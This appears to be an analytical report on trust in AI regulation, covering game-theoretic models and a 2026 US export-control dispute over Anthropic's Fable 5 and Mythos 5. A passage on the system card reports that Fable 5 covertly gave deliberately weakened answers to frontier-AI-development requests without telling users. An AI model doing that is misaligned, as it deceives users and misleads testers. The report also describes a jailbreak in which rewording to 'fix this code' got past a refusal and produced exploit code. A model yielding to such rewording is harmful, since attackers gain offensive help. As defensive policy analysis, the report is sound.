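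One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With these payoffs, regulators gain from enforcing against an unsafe developer once the reward is above 1. But when developers respond by becoming safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe systems return. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Even with the reward, trust did not develop if unsafe systems harmed users.

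The other remedy was to let users see the regulator's reputation and refuse systems overseen by a lax one. A lax regulator then got nothing. When enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly, a strict regulator got 3.5 if the developer was safe, and the remedy produced widespread trust, enforcement and safe systems. When enforcement reduced the payoff by 5, a strict regulator lost 1 even if everyone else cooperated, and the remedy mostly failed.

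These results support funding government testing and letting the public see how good it is. The United States was doing little to show the public this in late 2026, when CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But the model's payoffs are assumptions, and its regulator always catches an unsafe developer if it tries, so the model leaves out the information problem that makes trust important to real officials. Users in the model also cannot choose between competing products, developers cannot move to another country, and the race between developers is only partly captured.

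Later work added other players, such as the media in *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025). *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard for the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would. This could happen, for example, if the first company does less safety work because it expects the second to do it.

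*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) is more relevant to the information problem. It covers how to write rules that stop developers from exploiting their private information when a regulator can judge a system only by its answers to a limited set of tests.

### Trust as checking less often

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking a partner less often when checks are costly. This fits the earlier example, in which a test made the developer's honesty almost irrelevant. In their model, users and developers interact over ten rounds. Some users always adopt the system without checking it, and some never adopt it. A third group checks every time and stops using a system that proves unsafe. A fourth checks every time until a developer has been safe for three rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth also drops to checking a quarter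 of the time, but after three unsafe rounds, by which point it has stopped using the system.

A sale is again worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs 0.5. Suppose the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If a user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If a user always checks, the unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses the customer, so it averages 0.39 per round over the ten rounds. In a mix of these two kinds of user, a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one if more than about 11% of users always check. The users who never check then benefit from the others' checks without paying for them.

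This protection is fragile because users who see only safe systems have a reason to stop checking. In one set of simulations with the 0.1 penalty, developers came to build safe systems when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When the reduction was 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned the technology. If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, developers have a reason to keep their systems safe even when nobody checks.

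The finding supports occasional government checks on trusted as well as untrusted developers. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences between users and the possibility that some incidents stay hidden. The model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty, so it cannot show what happens when officials punish the wrong company.

### Language models as players

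In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game designed by Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator without communicating.

The two models often behaved in opposite ways. In single-round games, users played by GPT-4o trusted more when they could take the regulator's reputation into account, and mostly withheld trust when they could not. With Mistral Large, taking reputation into account led mostly to distrustful users, unsafe developers and lax regulators. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation with Mistral Large dipped and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' decisions reflect both the payoffs and patterns from their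 training data, and warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested whether language models understood a game about an AI development race before interpreting how they played it. Models that could recite the rules well were sometimes poor at keeping track of the game or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic could change their later moves, even though the rules stayed the same. A model that appears to distrust a regulator may therefore have miscalculated, so simulations with language models are weak evidence of how real companies and officials would behave.

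## The June 2026 export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, US officials decided in about a day to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. A third party had told them of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic insisted the weakness was minor, but the officials did not accept its word. The public record of that day consists mostly of Anthropic's statements, a post by David Sacks, and anonymous interviews with officials and company insiders.

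### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic itself claimed explicit approval. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

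Amazon's researchers, who were also testing Fable 5 that week, found a way past some of its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two sources familiar with Amazon said that he mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because attacks made with it could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and reportedly added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

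Axios' sources say Amazon acted more deliberately, calling officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name them or say whether they had tested the model themselves. If they were only passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little evidence.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it considered the export of Fable 5 a national security threat. These accounts are consistent only if officials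 spent the morning asking for the withdrawal and did not mention national security until the afternoon.

The 90 minutes would have ended at 2:30 p.m., but the calls continued. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) relies on three anonymous officials, who described tense conversations between Dario Amodei and officials including Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Fortune (2026), relaying Politico's account, reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump approved the restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

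Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company must obtain a licence before supplying the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but gave no reason for the restriction. Bloomberg reported these details after seeing a copy of the letter, in a story carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

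The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Officials had previously asked for this shutdown without success.

### Two accounts of the same flaw

Sacks publicly made the administration's case the next day. He wrote that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026), so his account is partly second-hand. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a single unnamed person who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

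| Question | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bypass work? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| How serious was it? | It gave access to a cyber weapon | It was narrow and revealed a few minor, known flaws | Disputed |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the bypass nor withdraw the model | A source close to the company says it did not refuse to resolve the issue | Disputed |
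| Did the government clear the release? | An official says Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government gave explicit approval | Anthropic's claim, unconfirmed |
| What evidence did Anthropic get from officials? | No public answer | Only verbal evidence | Anthropic's claim |
| Was there a 90-minute demand? | No public answer | Yes, according to a source at the company | Unnamed sources only |
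| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Yes, according to one person | Officials did not raise it in these talks | Unnamed source only |

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. His argument assumes that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and not just the harmless tasks that Fable 5's classifiers also block as a safety margin. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that summarised Politico's reporting, officials felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof". The findings did prove that the bypass worked, which Anthropic never denied, but a working bypass does not by itself prove that users gained new capabilities.

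On 12 June, Anthropic said only that the technique had identified a small number of flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every other model it tested could write the same code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and supported Anthropic on one point. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and that the report discussed no new flaws in real software. She also thought that officials had misread the report.

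The dispute over whether Anthropic refused may partly be about what counts as a refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Anthropic's representatives spent the afternoon arguing that the finding was not serious, and the models stayed online until the order came. Officials could describe this as a refusal, and the company as a discussion that the government cut short.

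Anthropic could hardly have fixed the bypass in 90 minutes, since it later worked on the problem for about two weeks. It could have suspended Fable 5 while it investigated. It would have lost revenue and customers' goodwill, but less than it did in the 18-day shutdown, and Mythos 5 might have stayed available to defenders.

The company called the order a misunderstanding. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

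### Why officials distrusted Anthropic

Officials had begun to lose confidence in Anthropic several weeks before Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos. After the administration approved the list, Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more organisations. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

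The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

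This history would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5 did not make it easier to misuse. Officials who were worried about which organisations had access to Mythos 5 would have had reason to restrict the model. Alternatively, they may have included it simply because the two products share an underlying model.

The anonymous complaints about Anthropic's conduct on 12 June concern its attitude more than its technology. One source told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident", and that the order would never have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official said that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now doubted their judgement: "They screwed us." Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'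 triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust.

The complaint gives some reason to doubt Anthropic, since a developer that dismisses a finding within hours might dismiss a serious one just as quickly. But Anthropic had read the report and could point to other models with the same abilities, a claim officials could have checked themselves.

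Sacks also called Anthropic inconsistent, saying it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then put its consumer product ahead of safety. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic had said in May that nobody had safeguards strong enough to release such models, and its case for Fable 5 depended on the new safeguards being good enough.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's executive order of 2 June. But the order set up a voluntary framework. Agencies had until August to create the process for assessing models, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow in June.

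### Why Anthropic distrusted the order

Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Two days after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved it right (Fortune, 2026). Sacks and a White House official both said the earlier dispute had nothing to do with the order. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order, but he did not run the department that issued it, and no published evidence shows that he asked for it.

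The government had also singled out one company. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. The official was comparing whole models, while Anthropic was claiming that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do the particular tasks the bypass had unlocked. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both accounts and concluded that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were murky.

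### Amazon's position

Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. It also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI models, Nova.

As an investor, Amazon stood to lose if it damaged Anthropic shortly before a share sale, which makes its warning more believable. As a cloud provider, it lost Fable 5 as a product but had customers to protect from attack. As a rival, it could gain from Anthropic's trouble. Jassy's reported remark about all frontier models suggests he wasn't trying to hurt one competitor, but the report comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to present him favourably.

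Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked, so Amazon's motives matter mainly because they may have affected how serious Jassy made it sound. Amazon says that it does not share details of its discussions with governments, and it would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that its staff had tested the model. Anthropic named Amazon as the source on 30 June. By then the two companies had reviewed the evidence together and were drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic may have accepted that Amazon acted in good faith, but it also depends on Amazon too heavily to quarrel with it publicly.

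### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether other available models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria he would use to lift the restriction and who would decide. They requested a reply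 by 26 June.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said his department had evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for the risk of a product reaching someone who should not have it. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

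Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

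Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the Commerce Department's own testers were less worried than the officials who issued the order. However, Anthropic had an interest in reporting the testers' views favourably.

The company also published four commitments to the government:

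- Early access. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Information about safeguards. Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its repairs, and give them its threat reports before publication.
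- Joint research. It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- A common standard. It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The second commitment is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, because officials would hear about a jailbreak from Anthropic as well as from a third party. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks count as significant, and it thought the June one was minor. The commitments also contain no deadlines or amounts, and the company acknowledged that they partly reflect work it was already doing.

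### Why the government reversed the order

The government may have lifted the controls because it learned that the flaw was minor, because Anthropic fixed it, because Anthropic promised closer cooperation, or because the shutdown had become too politically damaging.

Anthropic's tests on weaker models are the main new evidence that the flaw was minor. But the company had made much the same argument on 12 June, and Lutnick did not say in the published parts of his letters that the original concern was mistaken. If officials had decided the flaw was trivial, they would not have needed a classifier to block it, though they might have wanted one to avoid admitting an error.

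The new classifier fits the administration's stated demand better, since Sacks had written on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the bypass. However, the classifier does not explain why Mythos 5 came back first, with fewer safeguards. The government's control over the list of users explains that better. A classifier that stops one technique also does not meet the reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Officials must have lowered that demand, perhaps because the technical meetings convinced them that no developer could meet it.

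In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. These commitments would matter most if distrust was the main problem. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible. Early access also lets officials check Anthropic's claims themselves.

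Political and commercial pressure was growing at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported a Deutsche Bank strategist's warning that lasting restrictions would be bad news for US technology companies. By 19 June Trump had reportedly said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, according to a CNBC report on an Axios interview, relayed in The Config Pig's blog post *The Fable 5 Thaw* (2026). If so, his view had softened a week before the first models came back. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that officials had not cited industry criticism or foreign competition as reasons for the reversal, so outlets that did were offering their own analysis.

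Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove mentions its reliance on federal contracts and its planned share sale. The share sale probably mattered much more, because government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to the prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

The fix and the commitments together best explain the settlement's terms, since they match what Sacks had said the administration wanted and what Lutnick later wrote. Politics probably explains some of the speed, and may explain why officials accepted less than they had first demanded. This conclusion could change if the Commerce Department released its technical assessment. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress republished in October, Harris and Cho still wrote that the department had "reportedly" imposed the controls.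 In its prospectus, which Reuters saw that month, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again.

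## Security researchers as judges of the risk

On 14 June, two days after the export-control order, a group of security professionals sent an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook now at the security start-up Corridor, organised the letter. Until then, the technical argument had mostly been between Amazon and Anthropic, which both had money at stake. Security researchers looked like better judges, though they have interests of their own.

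### What researchers can check and what they want

A security researcher who has the details of a jailbreak can repeat it, run the same task on other models and publish the result for others to check, which few officials can do. Mistakes in either direction also hurt researchers. They have to defend against people who misuse a dangerous model if it stays on sale, and they lose a tool if the government withdraws a useful one.

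However, these two harms do not feel equally urgent, because the loss of the tool is certain and immediate, while the attack may never happen or may hit someone else. Some signatories also ran security companies, including Sophos, Socket and VulnCheck, and such companies can build frontier models into what they sell. Others, such as Bruce Schneier of Harvard and Eugene Spafford of Purdue, were academics.

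A bigger problem is that most of the signatories had not seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. AI Village, which runs public events for breaking AI models at the DEF CON hacker conference, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* bases its description of the jailbreak on Anthropic's public statement. The signatories knew from their own work what AI models do for defenders, but their signatures added little to what Anthropic and Moussouris had already said about the flaw itself.

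News reports gave different counts of the letter's signatories, probably because it was still collecting signatures. Turner, in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*, counted more than 50. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported about 100 on 15 June. An Associated Press story of 16 June, in Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), reported more than 100.

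### The argument of the open letter

The signatories agreed that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that they were "not uniquely good" at it. Many of them already used other models for the same work every day. The behaviour in Amazon's report was checking whether a piece of code is insecure, which they argued any model must be able to do to write secure code. They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better models it had not published. They concluded that the order took the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

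Not all of them thought that governments should regulate AI. But if the administration was going to restrict models, Turner reports, they wanted rules that were:

- grounded in scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia;
- created through a democratic rule-making process;
- enforced transparently and fairly, with time for companies to fix problems;
- no broader than the safety of the American public requires.

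The order plainly did not meet the second demand, because Lutnick imposed it by letter on one company about a day after Amazon's call. Whether it met the fourth depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

### "Fix this code"

Amazon's researchers gave code with known flaws and flaws they had planted to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused a request to review it "for security issues" but complied when the researchers wrote "fix this code" instead. They turned the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, which took several manual steps.

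Moussouris says this was "not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, who have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Kahn points out that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could find them with the same request.

She was well qualified: she had worked on security at Microsoft and sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, which makes her less independent than someone the government or a court might have picked. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

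Officials apparently distrusted her for a different reason. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". The source added that Chris Krebs's support for her analysis didn't help. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after Krebs contradicted his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Her politics did not affect whether the prompts worked, and officials who doubted her could have asked someone else to read the report.

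### Anthropic's retests

On 30 June Anthropic published the results of running the same tasks on other models. It said many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried could also reproduce Fable 5's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Along with those three, the models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

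Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted this result. However, Amazon had the original report and could have objected if the comparison was wrong. Instead, it was working with Anthropic on a common scale for such findings.

The tests also have a limitation that favours the government. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. If even Haiku could write the demonstration, the task was too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Amazon's researchers had used known and planted flaws. Someone who asked Fable 5 to "fix" unfamiliar code might have got results that Haiku could not match. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. A better test of that claim would give Fable 5 and weaker models the same prompt on much harder code.

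### The premises against the government's case

If Anthropic's retests are right, the claim that the model is not uniquely capable is true for the task in Amazon's report, but it is doubtful for the model as a whole, which is what officials were comparing. Anthropic itself wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model.

It is also true that the behaviour is ordinary defence, but attackers do the same work up to the point where they use the flaw. Fable 5 had refused the first request, so Anthropic had meant to block the task, and three ordinary words were enough to get around the block. An official could reasonably wonder what else a small change of wording would unlock. AI Village replied that determined attackers can get past the safeguards of any language model, so the government could not consistently require perfect resistance. That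 is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it does little to support releasing Fable 5, because Anthropic's case for selling a Mythos-class model to the public depended on its safeguards.

If rivals are months behind, a restriction can be useful only for those months. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were hardened. A few months would help with that. But there was no lead to protect for the specific behaviour Amazon reported, because Kimi K2.7 could already do it and an American order could not withdraw Kimi.

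The conclusion that the order harmed defenders more than attackers does not easily follow from the first premise, that other models do the job just as well. If so, both attackers and defenders lost little when Fable 5 went offline. AI Village argued that defenders had more to lose because the time between the report of a flaw and its first use in an attack has been shrinking, and many independent and open-source developers, often not US citizens, rely on AI coding tools to keep up. But these developers could also have switched to another model.

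The conclusion is stronger for Mythos 5 because only vetted organisations had that model. The order took it from defenders, while most attackers had never had it. The possible exception is the China-linked group that officials reportedly suspected of gaining access to Mythos.

The letter therefore made a good case that the reported bypass did not justify the order, but it did not show that a public release of Fable 5 was safe. On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity of the flaw as contested.

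### What the repair did

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The company's new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also thought that other American developers would now make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid a similar order.

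Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The repair therefore probably withholds little from attackers or defenders on this task. It hurts defenders when the classifier mistakenly blocks harder work that Opus 4.8 does less well.

In the same essay, she conceded that Chinese developers improve their models partly by distilling American ones, which means training on their output, and that the shutdown had inconvenienced them too. This weakens her case slightly, but she argued that they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models.

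### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, two for what the attacker gains and two for how quickly it could cause real harm. The last column applies the criteria to the published descriptions of the Amazon case and is not an official score.

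| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far beyond what widely available tools can do | Low, on Anthropic's retests |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low, since it found flaws and produced one demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Mixed, since the prompt was simple but the test scripts took manual work |
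| Discoverability | The technique is widely known | High, once Moussouris had published the wording |

The case probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. A technique does little extra harm if it only gives attackers something they already have, even if it is easy and well known, so a low capability gain makes the other criteria much less important. But the low score depends on retests with easy code. If the same prompt helped attackers much more on harder code, it would be a serious jailbreak because the technique is simple and well known. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in its minor category.

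Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework when Fable 5 returned in July. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described it as a scoring model to help companies and governments discuss the risk. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic promised to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirmed their severity.

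The companies proposing the scale in this form all sell access to frontier models and would benefit from low scores. The scale gives officials a common vocabulary, but it makes no one outside the industry responsible for assigning the score.

The reporting channel Anthropic opened alongside it is more useful to outsiders. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

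### The protest against hidden limits

Outside experts had criticized Anthropic only days before many of them defended its models. Hours after the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, AI researchers found a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document that describes the model's tests and limits. According to the paragraph, when Fable 5 detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. By contrast, when a request triggered its limits on cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model took over and the user saw a notice.

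Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joined the criticism.

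Anthropic estimated that the limit affected about 0.03% of traffic. It first defended the policy, then told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It agreed to make the limit visible but did not remove it.

The protesters were mostly AI researchers, while the signatories of Stamos's letter worked mainly in security. Both groups were defending their access to good models, first against Anthropic and the following week against the government. Officials should therefore expect outside experts to be biased towards access more than towards any particular developer.

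The critics also pointed out that deliberately weakened answers complicate verification, because a tester may conclude that the model lacks the skill, whereas a tester who gets a refusal knows that a safeguard may have been triggered.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Moussouris suggested printing "fix this code" on a T-shirt, with "this shirt is a munition" on the back. She was referring to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. American software makers therefore shipped weak versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility.

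Researchers argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls mainly weakened American products. Kahn recounts that in 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a shirt and encouraged people to wear it across the border. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued the government that year for the right to publish his encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that such code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The Clinton administration moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control in 1996 and lifted most limits on commercial products in 2000.

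The controls were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers showed that they could force many websites to use weak keys from the 1990s because the old code was still there. This supports Moussouris's view that excessive controls on a technology with both civilian and military uses weaken the country that imposes them.

The comparison between encryption and Fable 5 fails in two ways. Once someone has published an encryption method, no government can take it back, but Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the company switched it off within hours. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, though it can hide a crime, whereas a model that finds and exploits flaws can help someone break into a bank's computers. A restriction on such a model can therefore achieve more than the encryption controls did, even if it hinders defenders as much. The comparison works better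 for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely because companies were selling hacking tools to repressive governments. They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures in order to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered tools for making, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

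But a researcher who explains a flaw to a foreign software maker may have to share much the same technical knowledge. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the text as part of the US delegation, wrote in her first essay on Fable 5 that the language inadvertently covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Defenders would have had to wait for licences during an attack.

The Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015. Security researchers and companies objected so strongly that the department did not adopt it and asked the other members to change the original rule. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

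The members could write that exemption because disclosure and incident response are recognisable activities, with a flaw to report or an attack to stop. A request to "fix this code" does not reveal its purpose, so an exemption for defensive use of an AI model would have to depend on who the user is, as in trusted-access programmes, and would exclude unvetted defenders.

The two cases also differ in timing. American researchers could object to a proposed rule before it took effect, so the delays they feared were still a prediction. In June 2026, defenders objected after they had already lost access to the models. But Lutnick lifted his order after 18 days, while the Wassenaar members took four years to correct their mistake.

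### Cryptographers and the December assurance

On 3 December 2026, officials and six AI companies repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to a White House statement reported by CNA. Independent cryptographers had been able to check part of that claim.

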